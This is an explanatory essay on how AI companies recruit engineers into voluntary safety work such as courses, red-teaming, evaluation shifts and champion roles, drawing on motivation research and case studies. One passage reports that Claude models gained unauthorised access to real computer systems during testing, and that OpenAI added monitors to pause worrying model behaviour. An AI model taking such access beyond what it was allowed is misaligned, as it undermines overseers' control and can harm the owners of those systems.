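# Recruiting Engineers into Voluntary AI Safety Programmes

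## What these programmes are and what is known about them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence employ people whose whole job is to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some companies also ask engineers with other jobs to help, for instance by taking a course, attacking a model before its release to find weaknesses, or advising their immediate colleagues. A safety programme is voluntary if engineers may decline to take part without breaking a rule of their job. Companies and researchers often classify this work as responsible AI (RAI), which also covers fairness, privacy and transparency.

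Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a request of this sort in a February 2023 memo, asking every employee to spend two to four hours that week testing Bard, the chatbot Google was about to release. A week earlier, Bard had got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong in a public demonstration. According to Business Insider, whose reporters saw the memo, thousands of people inside and outside the company were already sending in feedback on the quality, safety and "groundedness" of Bard's answers (roughly, whether they had a sound basis). The head of search, Prabhakar Raghavan, also emailed staff a page of dos and don'ts for rewriting bad answers, and according to 9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers*, he offered those who helped a badge on their internal profile.

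A hypothetical Google Maps engineer who read that memo would have had to find 5 to 10 per cent of a forty-hour week for a product that another team would launch. Delivery pressure, the demand to ship products by a set date, would have made that time harder to find. CNBC reported that Google's leaders spoke of a "great responsibility to get it right", which appealed to intrinsic motivation, or doing something for its own interest or value. The badge appealed to extrinsic motivation, or doing something for a reward or to avoid a penalty.

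Much of what Google wanted was ordinary product testing. *Google CEO Wants Employees To Fix Problematic Bard AI Chatbot* (Rowe, 2023) uses the trade name "dogfooding" for staff using a product as a customer would. Safety was one of several topics in Google's memo, so a volunteer could have responded by correcting a date or by coaxing the chatbot into giving dangerous advice.

### The forms the work takes

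Courses are the least demanding of these programmes for engineers. Microsoft requires all employees to take an ethics course that includes responsible AI, and 99 per cent had completed it by January 2025, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Microsoft also runs optional sessions. Seven sessions on responsible AI in a 2024 learning series drew 6,798 attendees in total, and a later event with 22 sessions had a live audience of 1,020.

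Totals like these are hard to interpret. An average of about 970 people a session could mean that the same 970 people came to all seven sessions, or that nobody came to more than one. A recruiter would want to know uptake, the share of invited people who take part at least once, and retention, the share of those who started who are still taking part after a stated time. An attendance total gives neither, because it counts regulars once per visit and leaves out everyone who was invited but never came. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives newer figures with the same problem. It reports more than 45 sessions since January 2026 with over 4,000 attendees, and workshops that drew more than 3,000 engineers. The workshops taught threat modelling for AI agents, which means working out in advance how a system that acts through software tools could go wrong or come under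 an attacker's control. Some of the 3,000 may have come out of interest and some because a manager sent them.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that the fault can be fixed. A red-teaming event takes an afternoon or a day, and an engineer can attend one without committing to more. Microsoft offers its staff hackathons on responsible AI, which have a similar format. Evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It suits a fixed shift, with two hours of running set questions and scoring the answers, much as Google's request implied. Red-teaming results can also be used in evaluation. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes RAMPART, a tool that turns a red team's findings into tests that engineers can rerun whenever the system changes.

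A champion is an engineer who promotes safety or security work inside their own team while keeping their ordinary job. Unlike a workshop or a shift, the commitment has no natural end. Most engineers are non-champions, who have neither a formal safety role nor a prior wish to promote the work, and a programme has to reach them to grow.

The largest commitment is a temporary transfer to a safety or security team. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026. The engineers joined the security, reliability and privacy teams while product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic published its own account, *Improving our alignment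 and security efforts* (2026), on 31 August, a month after disclosing that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. Both news reports describe the moves as reassignments, which suggests a management decision, and neither offers evidence that the engineers volunteered. The case shows that a developer was willing to move many product engineers to security work, but it gives little indication of how many would have volunteered if asked.

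### Why a company wants volunteers and specialists

A company can count on full-time staff more than on volunteers, who are free to say no. Fortune reported that OpenAI, after its own incidents in 2026, introduced monitoring tools designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and to pause the activity automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. It would be hard to staff such a system with volunteers. Full-time specialists also have authority. At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI leads the review of sensitive uses of AI, while champions advise colleagues and pass difficult questions upwards.

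Specialists are scarce. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, and the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. That is roughly one operation for every 25 products or features, though the two periods only partly overlap and one operation may well cover several features. The Red Team cannot test everything, and the company reserves it for novel, high-impact systems. Product teams also make their own risk assessments, so each team needs someone who knows how to do them.

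Champions also help by working alongside the people they advise. In the World Economic Forum's *How global tech companies can champion ethical AI* (2020), Microsoft said it had champions because ethics was new to most employees and because it needed people with some knowledge of the subject in every part of the company. A champion who was a data scientist could explain a harm in terms other data scientists use. In sales teams, champions advised on sensitive uses of AI in customers' requests for proposals.

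The hope is that someone in such a role will spread a practice from person to person through a group, a process called diffusion. Diffusion works best through opinion leaders, people whose advice colleagues seek and follow, whatever their rank. Microsoft's description put passion and commitment above seniority in choosing a champion. That makes rank less important but doesn't ensure that the champion has influence, since the most committed engineer in a team may be someone nobody consults.

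### From advocates to job titles

Microsoft borrowed the idea from its own earlier programmes. By 2020 it had had "Champs" in security, open source and other fields for years. By its account, the security work began with a 2002 memo by Bill Gates on "Trustworthy Computing", which led to the Security Development Lifecycle, the company's process for building secure software. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, similarly prompted its privacy work. In both fields, the long effort to change habits came after an order or a law. For responsible AI, the account instead lists smaller steps: an opinion piece by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2016, an internal ethics committee in 2017 and a book in 2018. The account is the company's own, and it includes no measurement of what the security champions achieved.

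In 2020, the duties of Responsible AI Champs were to raise awareness in their teams, help those teams apply the prescribed practices, advise leaders on benefits and possible harms, escalate sensitive cases and recruit more enthusiasts. They did this on top of a full-time job, because of their interest or standing in the subject.

Microsoft then added more paid posts to work alongside its champions. In May 2023 Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, announced more hiring for the work, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). By 2025 the company had corporate vice presidents who answered for their group's compliance, Division Leads who ran the process, and Lead Responsible AI Champs who worked with the Division Leads to carry out procedures and, in Microsoft's words, "ensure adherence to our policies". In 2020 the company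 had called the Champ an "advocate and evangelist". In its 2026 description, champions across the product groups support the day-to-day implementation of the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook. The description doesn't make clear whether champions still volunteer or are picked by a division leader.

Other companies seem to have moved the same way. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies and found a shift from individual advocates to specialist roles. In the early studies, fairness testing (checking whether a system treats groups of people differently) was often one developer's own initiative. Some developers found a bias by chance, and others began testing after a water-cooler conversation. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated testing pipelines and job titles such as RAI (responsible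 AI) software engineer or AI ethics specialist. Good documentation, previously self-motivated and seldom rewarded, now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets.

Deng and colleagues call the shift incomplete, and part of it could come from sampling. Once a job title exists, researchers can recruit people by that title, and those people will describe an organised practice. But the direction of the shift agrees with Microsoft's own account. Early advocates had to invent the work and defend it, whereas a volunteer in 2026 more often joins something that a paid colleague already runs. This should make joining easier, but it may also discourage people who now see safety as somebody else's job. No study in the review tested either effect.

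### What interviews can show about taking part

The review is the widest survey of this research. Deng and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed studies, published from 2018 to August 2025, in which researchers had collected evidence from people who work on AI in industry. They started from 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer-science databases by keyword. To find work from other disciplines, they also searched Web of Science, Sage, PubMed and Springer, but read only the first 300 results of each query. They then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They excluded studies of general software engineering, so the review would leave out research on security champions in ordinary software teams.

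Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys, and 26 used workshops. Some combined methods. Three studies used contextual inquiry, in which the researcher watches people at work, and two ran controlled experiments.

The review's coverage has gaps that matter especially for AI developers. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, such as models that score loan applications, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. The American share is uncertain, because the review gives it as about 80 per cent of papers in one passage and 38 per cent in another. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had already published studies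 that qualified for inclusion. The review is about responsible AI practice in general, and recruiting volunteers is a side issue in it.

Interviews are good for finding out what happens and how people make sense of it. An engineer can explain that she left a red-teaming group because its meetings clashed with her team's release day, a reason that a questionnaire might not have covered. When more than 120 papers mention that companies rank RAI work below other AI development, the obstacle is unlikely to be just one interviewee's grievance. But interviews cannot show how many more engineers would join if the obstacle went away.

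Interviewing only the engineers who joined cannot show whether caring about safety made them more likely to join. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, 30 of them become champions, and 24 of the 30 tell an interviewer they joined because they care about safety. If 800 of the 1,000 engineers care about safety, then 3 per cent of those who care joined (24 of 800), as did 3 per cent of those who don't (6 of 200), so interest made no difference. If only 300 care, the rates are 8 per cent and under 1 per cent. The interviews would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires data on the engineers who did not join.

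Even if engineers who care about safety join more often, their concern may not be the cause. They may also work for managers who protect their time, which lets them join. Claims about what a programme achieves have a similar problem. If champions write safer code than their colleagues, they may have done so before anyone recruited them. A difference between participants and others that existed before the programme, but can be mistaken for its result, is called a selection effect. Participants' own explanations may also be unreliable, because people reconstruct their motives afterwards and few will tell a researcher that they joined for a badge.

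Some study designs provide stronger evidence than a single round of interviews. In one study in the review, Vaast returned in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020, and they described a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. Because the people were the same, a different sample cannot explain the change in their answers, but other events of those three years could. Isolating a cause requires varying it deliberately. For example, a company could randomly select 500 of its 1,000 engineers and offer them a badge for testing a model, send the other 500 the same invitation without the badge, and count how many from each group take part. Random assignment would spread interested engineers and helpful managers about evenly across the two groups, so a clear difference in uptake would be due to the badge.

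## Why some engineers join and most do not

The badge experiment would show whether a badge raises uptake, but a company needs some idea of why engineers accept or ignore an invitation before it can choose what to test. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in the 1980s, is one of the most influential accounts of motivation at work. Unlike many other theories, it considers what kind of motivation a worker has as well as how much. For example, two engineers may turn up for the same evaluation shift, one because her manager is recording who attends and the other because he likes finding faults. According to the theory, he is likely to do better work and to feel better about it.

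*Self-determination theory in the workplace* (Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues, 2026) describes six types of motivation, from none at all to pure enjoyment. It uses "regulation" to mean whatever governs the behaviour. The table applies each type to an invitation to join a team that spends two hours a week testing a model for dangerous answers. The engineers' thoughts are invented.

| Type | What moves the person | What an invited engineer might think |
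|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | Nothing, because the task seems worthless or too hard | "This isn't for me." |
| External regulation | A reward, or the wish to avoid a penalty | "My manager will see who signed up." |
| Introjected regulation | Pride, guilt or shame | "I'd feel bad saying no." |
| Identified regulation | A belief that the task matters | "Scoring answers is dull, but somebody has to catch the bad ones." |
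| Integrated regulation | A sense that the task is part of who they are | "I'm the sort of engineer who tests what we ship." |
| Intrinsic motivation | Interest and enjoyment | "I like finding ways to break it." |

Psychologists call external and introjected regulation "controlled" motivation, and the last three types "autonomous". *Beyond intrinsic and extrinsic motivation* (Van den Broeck, Howard and colleagues, 2021) pooled 124 samples of workers to see which types go with which behaviour. Identified regulation predicted both performance and organisational citizenship behaviour, meaning help that goes beyond the duties of the job, better than intrinsic motivation did. Joining a voluntary safety programme is close to that kind of help. External regulation had little connection with behaviour and was associated with worse well-being.

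If this carries over to AI companies, an engineer who thinks evaluation matters may be a better recruit than one who merely enjoys it, because much of the work is rerunning the same questions. Enjoyment alone might be enough to keep people red-teaming. Both are guesses from general research on work. The pooled results are correlations, and an engineer who does a task well may come to value it afterwards. Gagné also co-wrote both the pooled analysis and the 2026 review, so the two are not independent. Gagné and colleagues do cite better evidence of cause, from pooled studies of workplace interventions in which better support for employees' psychological needs improved their motivation.

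### Three needs, applied to an invitation

*Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) defines the three needs as autonomy, a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions; competence, a feeling of mastery; and relatedness, a sense of belonging and connection. Most of the evidence it reviews comes from classrooms.

Being free to decline a programme does not automatically give engineers autonomy. Ryan and Deci point out that a choice does little for autonomy if nobody wants the options or if people choose under subtle pressure. An engineer who can pick the Tuesday or the Thursday shift, but has no say in what she tests, has little meaningful choice. If her director is copied in on the email, she may not feel free to refuse. Letting her test for a harm that worries her, such as a leak of customer data from her own product, would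 give her more ownership. So would a good reason for the work, because people can feel autonomous even without options if they accept the value of what they are doing. Wording may matter too. In one classroom study that Ryan and Deci describe, students whose teachers used controlling words such as "should" and "have to" reported less autonomous motivation.

To feel competent, an engineer needs to know what the work requires and whether she is doing it well. An invitation could state the background she needs and include a scored example, and an experienced evaluator could check her first batch of answers. Ryan and Deci call this kind of support "structure" and distinguish it from control. A scoring guide would count as structure, but a quota of fifty answers a week would be closer to control.

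Relatedness depends on who else takes part. An engineer who shares a shift with two teammates has colleagues in the programme, while one who scores answers alone for an office she has never dealt with has none. Belonging matters to many software engineers. In *Why Do We Code?*, Chang, Guizani and Johnson (2025) interviewed 15 of them and found that barriers to belonging were the only kind of difficulty that persisted from their education into their careers.

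### What moves developers towards security work

Software security resembles AI safety work in that it is rarely a developer's main task and its success is hard to see, because success means that nothing happens. In *Motivations and Amotivations for Software Security*, Assal and Chiasson (2018) interviewed 13 professional developers for about an hour each. They recruited participants through development forums, social media groups and acquaintances, and stopped when new interviews added no new themes.

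The only intrinsic motive in those interviews was the challenge of writing secure code, which some developers set themselves. One of them tried to submit work that reviewers would have no comments on. Most of the other motives that came from the developers themselves were forms of identified regulation, such as professional responsibility, concern for users and awareness of how much damage a small mistake could do. Colleagues mattered too. One developer said that seeing others spend time on security made it look worthwhile, and that he might not bother in a company where nobody worked on it. The external motives included prestige, career advancement, fear of an audit and pressure from superiors.

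Developers who neglected security gave several reasons. Some felt unable to address it because they had no budget, staff, expertise or plan. Others saw no point because they thought attackers would ignore their product or that security was another team's job. One said he gave ordinary bugs priority because he would be blamed more for them than for bad security decisions. A few reportedly resisted secure methods that conflicted with how they liked to code. Assal and Chiasson present these results as preliminary, and 13 interviews cannot show how common each reason is.

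Assal and Chiasson's survey the following year, *Think secure from the beginning* (2019), gives some idea of the ranking. They recruited 140 developers in Canada and the United States through a paid survey service and their own contacts, then discarded 17 poor responses. The remaining 123 developers averaged 16 years' experience, and about half worked at companies with 1,000 or more employees. Respondents rated 21 possible reasons for caring about security and 29 for putting it off.

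The six reasons for caring about security that drew the most agreement all came from the developers themselves. They included understanding the implications of their code, enjoying security tasks and caring about users. Financial reward came last, but that result is weaker than it looks because developers were asked whether their security efforts "are financially rewarding". A developer whose employer pays nothing extra for security would disagree, even if she would like the money. The survey offered a "not applicable" option, but there is no way to know whether everyone in that position used it.

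The highest-ranked reason for putting security off was the lack of a formal plan or process, followed by not knowing of tools that could analyse the code. A statement that the team cared more about delivering features on time ranked third, while "I do not have time to address software security" ranked only eighteenth. The difference suggests that these developers saw the shortage of time more as their team's decision about priorities than as a problem with their own schedules. Reasons to do with company resources and priorities were more common at firms with fewer than 500 employees.

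Respondents disagreed with most of the 29 statements, so the survey ranks reasons that few people admitted to. The answers are self-reported, and developers may find it easier to blame the lack of a plan than to admit they don't care. The survey questions were also about why people care about security in their own code, whereas volunteering to test another team's model takes more effort and benefits the volunteer's own product less.

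### Interest and surroundings together

If both the person and the workplace matter, it helps to consider them jointly. Three computer scientists in Cork, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2021), in *Understanding Developer Security Archetypes*, placed developers on two scales: their personal interest in security and the support their surroundings give it. The combinations produce four types, or archetypes:

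- Champions are interested in security and work where they have support and resources for it.
- Heroes are interested but work where security has no priority, so they may be the only person on a team who checks for faults.
- Pragmatists have no interest in security but do have tools and training, and they follow secure processes that the company requires, provided these aren't too inconvenient.
- Optimists have neither the interest nor the support. They assume that their code is probably fine or that somebody else is looking after it.

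(A Champion in this sense need not promote anything to colleagues, unlike the champions at Microsoft.)

The archetypes show that engineers who decline an invitation may have little in common. A Hero may want to join the evaluation team but have a manager who won't release her, while a Pragmatist has a manager who would release him but doesn't want to go. Both appear in the records as people who did not sign up. Ryan and colleagues warn that training Optimists until they become interested would only turn them into Heroes, still without the support they need. A programme that makes engineers enthusiastic when their team has no spare hours could leave them in the same position.

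The archetypes come from a position paper with no data of its own, so the share of developers in each group is unknown. Real people fall somewhere along the scales. *Secure Coding in Organisations* (Ryan, 2024), a doctoral thesis by the paper's lead author, gives some support for treating interest and surroundings separately. Her interviews suggest that developers often defer to others when nobody has told them to prioritise security, though some are motivated to code securely whatever management wants.

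### Developers who already work on AI risks

Interviews at IBM come closer to AI safety work. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked 35 developers from different product teams about the risks of agentic AI, which uses software tools and takes several steps on its own towards a goal. All 35 had already worked on such risks in some way, so the sample probably leaves out the engineers who are least interested. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product and explained the order.

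Developers tended to prioritise risks that threatened the product's success. Fourteen gave priority to risks that would make the agent worse at its task, 13 to risks that would deter users, 12 to failures after launch and 11 to breaches of regulation. Harms beyond the product, such as lost jobs, got less attention. One developer postponed work on the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust because it came much later on the product's road map.

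Many ways of reducing risk also had drawbacks for the product. Twenty-two of the 35 developers mentioned the extra engineering, and 12 said that restricting an agent could make it less useful. Fifteen described risks as partly outside their control or responsibility, ten said the work competed with business priorities and nine mentioned time pressure. These figures count only the developers who raised each subject in conversation, so others may have had the same concerns.

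The interviews suggest that a company would find it easier to recruit testers for an agent that might delete a customer's files than for one that might put the customer's staff out of work, although they were about developers' own products and nobody was being asked to volunteer. Letting volunteers choose what they test, as advised, supports their autonomy, but if everyone chooses risks to the product, the wider harms will go untested unless the company assigns paid staff to test for them.

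### Four reasons for not taking part

An engineer may stay away because she doesn't see the relevance of the work, lacks the skill, lacks the time or thinks it is someone else's job. Researchers often group these causes together. In their interview study, Assal and Chiasson put shortages of time and staff under a perceived lack of competence, and "not my responsibility" under a lack of interest, relevance or value. Lee and colleagues treat both time pressure and unclear ownership as barriers to motivation. Those groupings are reasonable for describing attitudes, but a recruiter needs finer ones. For example, a six-hour course might help an engineer who lacks skill but would add to the workload of one who lacks time.

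None of these studies tested whether more engineers join when the remedy matches their reason for not joining, so the checks below are suggestions. Asking engineers directly why they haven't joined is a sensible start, and the survey's 29 statements could be adapted into a short questionnaire. But "I'm too busy" can be a polite refusal, so the answers are worth comparing with what people do.

#### The engineer does not see the relevance

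Before mentioning the programme, a recruiter could ask engineers to describe one way their own product might harm somebody. An engineer who cannot think of any, or who says that nobody would bother to attack it, probably doesn't see why the invitation is meant for her. The belief that one's software is not prone to attack ranked fourth among the 29 reasons in the survey. Freeing two hours of her week would not help, because she would spend them on her product. A course in evaluation methods would also fail, because she doesn't yet see why she would need them.

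A real failure in an engineer's own software may be more persuasive. Of 43 survey respondents whose software had suffered a security problem, 79 per cent said the experience had made them more concerned about security over the long term. But developers do not always act when shown a fault. Ryan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers interviewed 15 developers about insecure code in their GitHub projects. Afterwards two developers fixed their projects, one deleted the project, one deleted the whole account and the other 11 did nothing. Perhaps those projects no longer mattered to their owners, so a recruiter would do better to pick a failure in something the engineer is still responsible for.

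#### The engineer lacks the skill

A small sample task is a good way to find out whether lack of skill is keeping an engineer from joining. The recruiter could ask her to write three test questions for her own product and describe a safe answer to each. If she tries and gets stuck, or asks what counts as a failure, she needs help with the method. If she never opens the task, skill is probably not the first obstacle. Noticing who comes to an introductory talk but avoids the practical session after it also helps.

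Telling this engineer again that safety is important would not help. She may already agree, and the reminder could simply make her feel guilty. She needs practice, feedback and tools that handle some of the work. Ryan and colleagues summarise an experiment in which students asked to write secure code did better when they also had to use a programming library with built-in security helpers.

The whole field lacks some skills. At IBM, ten of the 35 developers struggled to assess the risks of agents, and 13 said that mature ways of controlling them did not exist yet. One who worked on a legal and compliance agent said there was almost no way to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Volunteers who struggle with problems like these may conclude that they aren't good enough. Programmes might keep them by explaining at the start that specialists struggle too.

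#### The engineer lacks the time

Engineers with too little time tend to sign up and then miss the session, or accept invitations in quiet weeks and refuse them before a release. A stronger check is to choose at random half of the engineers who said they were too busy and have their managers remove two hours of other work. If that half is no more likely to attend than the rest, either time was not the main obstacle or the managers did not really free it. When lack of time is the obstacle, persuasion and training are wasted because neither reduces an engineer's workload.

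#### The engineer thinks it is someone else's job

A recruiter could detect this cause by asking several members of a team, separately, who would test their product for a particular harm and who would repair it. If they name different people, nobody owns the problem. If they all name a central safety team, they think the problem belongs to that team and will see an invitation to help as a mistake. One IBM developer said, "I'm the tech guy." He explained that he was responsible for reproducible results, but that the organisation was responsible when the system fell short. He did not really see regulatory concerns as his either.

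Neither skills training nor free hours would help him. Stressing how serious the harm is could even backfire, since a very serious problem sounds like one for specialists. He needs a specific request about a specific part of the system, from somebody whose requests he normally acts on. A laboratory study gives some idea of how much an explicit request can matter. Ryan and colleagues report that when researchers gave 20 students a programming task and told only ten to make the code secure, none of the other ten tried. But those were students doing a short exercise, and a working engineer has more reasons to ignore a request.

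#### Testing the causes side by side

Many engineers will have two or three of these reasons at once. A company with 500 people who ignored its invitation could divide them at random into five equal groups. The first would be shown a failure in their own product, the second would get a practice session, the third would have two hours cleared in their schedules, and the fourth would get a personal request from their manager. The fifth would get the original invitation again, for comparison. With 100 people in each group, a difference between five and eight acceptances could easily be chance, but a difference between five and 15 probably would not be.

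The company should also check its own arrangements before blaming low participation on its engineers. The top reason given in the survey for neglecting security was the lack of a formal plan, which is an organisational fault. An engineer with the interest, skill and time to take part may still not join if nobody can tell her what she would be testing or what will happen to the results.

Unclear ownership is the hardest of the four causes for a voluntary programme to remove. A manager can make ownership clear by making testing for a certain harm part of an engineer's job, but the work is then no longer voluntary.

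## Choosing between volunteers, nominees and a requirement

A company can invite engineers to volunteer, approach particular engineers, ask managers to nominate people, tell each team to supply someone, or write the duty into everyone's job. The table compares these five methods. Its entries are inferences, mostly from the research on motivation, not measurements.

| Method | Coverage | Motivation | Who is likely to arrive |
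|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Patchy, because some teams have nobody who is interested | Mostly autonomous | Engineers who already care and can find the time |
| Personal invitation | Better, if the recruiter looks beyond her own contacts | Autonomous if it is easy to refuse | People the recruiter knows or has heard about |
| Nomination by a manager | Good where managers cooperate | Depends on whether the manager asked the engineer first | People the manager trusts, or can most easily spare |
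| One person from each team | Complete on paper | Mixed | Whoever the team agrees on |
| Duty on everyone | Complete on paper | External for those with no interest | Everyone, including sceptics |

An open call leaves engineers the most freedom, but it only works on people who read it and think it is meant for them. A personal invitation can reach others. *Why Diversity Programs Fail* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2016) describes American companies that sent managers to recruit women and minorities at colleges. Executives sometimes invited managers they thought would be good at it, but let them refuse, and interviews suggested that these managers took part willingly. The interviews don't show how many of them would have answered an open call, so we don't know how much the personal invitation helped.

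When managers nominate engineers, the choice depends partly on what the manager thinks of the programme. A manager who values it may send their best engineer, while one who resents it may send whoever is least busy. The nominated engineer may be free to decline, but would have to refuse the person who reviews their performance.

### A programme that changed to volunteers

*Security Champions*, a case study from the software security non-profit OWASP, covers four years at a company with more than 15 development teams. It is one practitioner's account of a programme they ran. It gives only a rough idea of attendance and no count of security faults.

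The company could not put a security specialist in every team, so the organiser asked each team leader to name one person who was interested in security. The nominees had to attend a weekly two-hour meeting, which included a lecture, and do homework afterwards. Within a few weeks many had stopped coming. They said the amount of material was overwhelming, and the organiser concluded that some had never been very interested. The leaders had been asked for interested people, so they either misjudged their colleagues or named someone just to comply.

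The organiser then limited the group to volunteers and stopped expecting every team to have a representative. About half of the original members came back. The group now met every two weeks and held workshops instead of lectures. Members participated more actively and noticed more security problems in their daily work, but some teams no longer had a champion.

The organiser also halved the meeting time and changed the format, so the improvement may not have come from volunteering. Either change might have brought people back even if the company had kept choosing them the same way. The half who returned were probably the keenest to begin with, so the group would have seemed more engaged even if no individual had changed.

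The organiser later found a way to fill the gaps without making anyone join. Projects at the company needed formal approval from the central application security team, and waiting for it sometimes delayed development. The organiser let champions give some of these approvals. A team with a champion could avoid the delay, and most teams soon wanted one. The organiser also invited employees as they joined the company and had champions teach one another in 15-minute talks, and by the end there were more champions than teams.

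An AI company could copy the arrangement OWASP describes by letting trained champions approve minor changes to a chatbot's standing instructions. The weakness is that champions would be approving work their own colleagues want to ship. The central team could keep the high-risk approvals and recheck a sample of those the champions make. OWASP's account doesn't mention whether champions were as careful as the specialists they replaced.

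### Whether voluntary training works better

Research on diversity programmes gives some support to the claim that people learn more from training they choose. Dobbin and Kalev analysed three decades of data from more than 800 American companies. In the five years after companies introduced compulsory diversity training for managers, the share of managers who were black women fell by 9 per cent on average, and the shares of Asian-American men and women fell by 4 to 5 per cent. After voluntary training, the shares of black men, Hispanic men, and Asian-American men and women rose by 9 to 13 per cent. They suggest that people who choose to attend conclude that they must favour diversity, while those who have to attend often resent it.

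The percentages are relative changes from small starting shares. Black men held 2.4 per cent of management jobs in the average workplace over the period, so a rise of 13 per cent would bring their share to about 2.7 per cent.

The same two researchers, Kalev and Dobbin, explain the method in a working paper, *Does Diversity Training Increase Corporate Diversity?* They studied 805 workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They took the race and sex of managers from employers' annual reports to the federal government, and the type of training and its start date from a survey of human resources staff. They then compared the make-up of each workplace's management before and after training began, allowing for national trends and many other influences, such as workplace size, discrimination lawsuits and other diversity programmes.

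But these companies were not randomly assigned to voluntary or compulsory training, so the difference could be a selection effect. Companies may have made the course optional because their managers already supported its aim.

Kalev and Dobbin checked for such problems. Their results held when they left out companies that had started training within five years of a discrimination lawsuit. They also checked whether the make-up of management had begun to shift in the three years before training started, which would suggest another cause. It had for a few combinations of training and group, but they judged that the overall pattern still held. These checks make some alternative explanations less likely, but they are weaker evidence than random assignment would provide.

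The voluntary group was also small. About 30 per cent of the workplaces gave managers diversity training, and 80 per cent of those made it compulsory, which leaves roughly 50 workplaces with voluntary courses. The magazine article reports no decline for white women after voluntary training, but the working paper's estimate for them is negative and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

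The results of compulsory training depended heavily on what the courses covered. About a quarter of the workplaces with compulsory training taught managers only about cultural differences. In those workplaces, the shares of white women and of black, Hispanic and Asian-American men in management rose. For black and Hispanic men, the estimated gains were larger than the gains after voluntary training. The declines followed courses that covered discrimination law. Kalev and Dobbin suggest that managers saw those courses as outside pressure. The declines largely disappeared at companies with federal contracts, where managers could see a business reason for the training.

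So the reason a company gives for a course may matter as much as whether people have to attend. If the same is true of AI safety, engineers may resent a compulsory course that is mainly about the fines the company could face. They may be more willing to attend one about failures in products like their own.

Diversity training is only partly comparable to AI safety work. It is meant to change how managers treat people over many years and many decisions, whereas an engineer on an evaluation shift produces work that a colleague can check the same afternoon. She may run the set questions correctly even if she does not want to be there. Resentment would probably do more harm in red-teaming, where finding a new fault takes persistence and imagination.

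### Compulsory training that people ignore

Security training is a more recent test of what compulsion achieves. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Over eight months, the organisation ran ten simulated phishing campaigns, sending staff emails that imitated those criminals use to steal passwords or install harmful software. Employees failed if they clicked the link in the email.

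Every employee there has to complete an online security course once a year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had completed it and how likely they were to fail. This part of the study was not randomised. Because the course is compulsory, the comparison is mainly between recent and older training, and it shows little about how staff would do with no training.

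The other part was an experiment in which the organisation randomly assigned employees to groups. Those who clicked on a fake link saw either an error page or one of four kinds of training page, depending on their group. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 per cent. The choice of email mattered far more, since some fooled 1 or 2 per cent of recipients and others more than 30 per cent.

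The effect was small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24 per cent of users formally completed the material. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that about three-quarters of employees spent a minute or less on it. Users who completed an interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later fake link. But Ho and colleagues leave open whether the training caused this, because people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway.

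Singling out the people who seem to need training most may not work either. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study in which employees who had failed at least five simulations in two years had to take an intensive course. They still failed more often than other staff in the next five simulations, though the course may have helped them somewhat, since they started from a worse position.

The San Diego study had no group of volunteers, so it cannot show that volunteers would have learned more. It does show that a company can give people training without getting them to pay attention. The 99 per cent completion rate for Microsoft's compulsory ethics course is good evidence that people took the course, but not that they learned from it. Engineers required to attend a red-teaming session could likewise spend it answering email.

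### The case for a requirement

Volunteers may pay more attention, but some people who need the training won't volunteer. Kalev and Dobbin acknowledge earlier research in which voluntary diversity training attracted people who were already committed and missed the sceptics. After a race discrimination settlement at the oil company Texaco, a court-appointed task force recommended compulsory training for supervisors because those who needed it most might be the least likely to respond to encouragement. Kalev and Dobbin think Texaco should ignore that advice, since their results suggest that compulsory training often backfires.

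The argument for compulsion is stronger for testing than for courses. A sceptical manager who skips a course misses a lesson that might not have changed her mind, but if a team has no volunteer to test its product, a fault may reach customers. Teams without volunteers may also be riskier than average, because their engineers may be too rushed to join or may assume that their product is harmless and never check.

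Relying on volunteers could leave many teams without one. Suppose a company has 40 teams of ten engineers, and each engineer independently has a 5 per cent chance of volunteering. The company can expect 20 volunteers, but some teams will have two or three. The chance that a given team has none is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent, so on average 24 of the 40 teams would have no volunteer. To reduce that to two teams, about 26 per cent of all engineers would have to volunteer. In practice, interest is likely to cluster, because colleagues influence one another and some products attract people who care about safety, so even more teams could have none.

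A requirement also has drawbacks. People with no interest may do only the minimum, and training everyone leaves less time for each person. In the same company, a two-hour course for all 400 engineers would take 800 hours, which is enough to give each of the 20 volunteers a full working week of training and practice. The short course would be better for teaching everyone how to report a problem, but the longer training would be better if the company needs people who can find problems.

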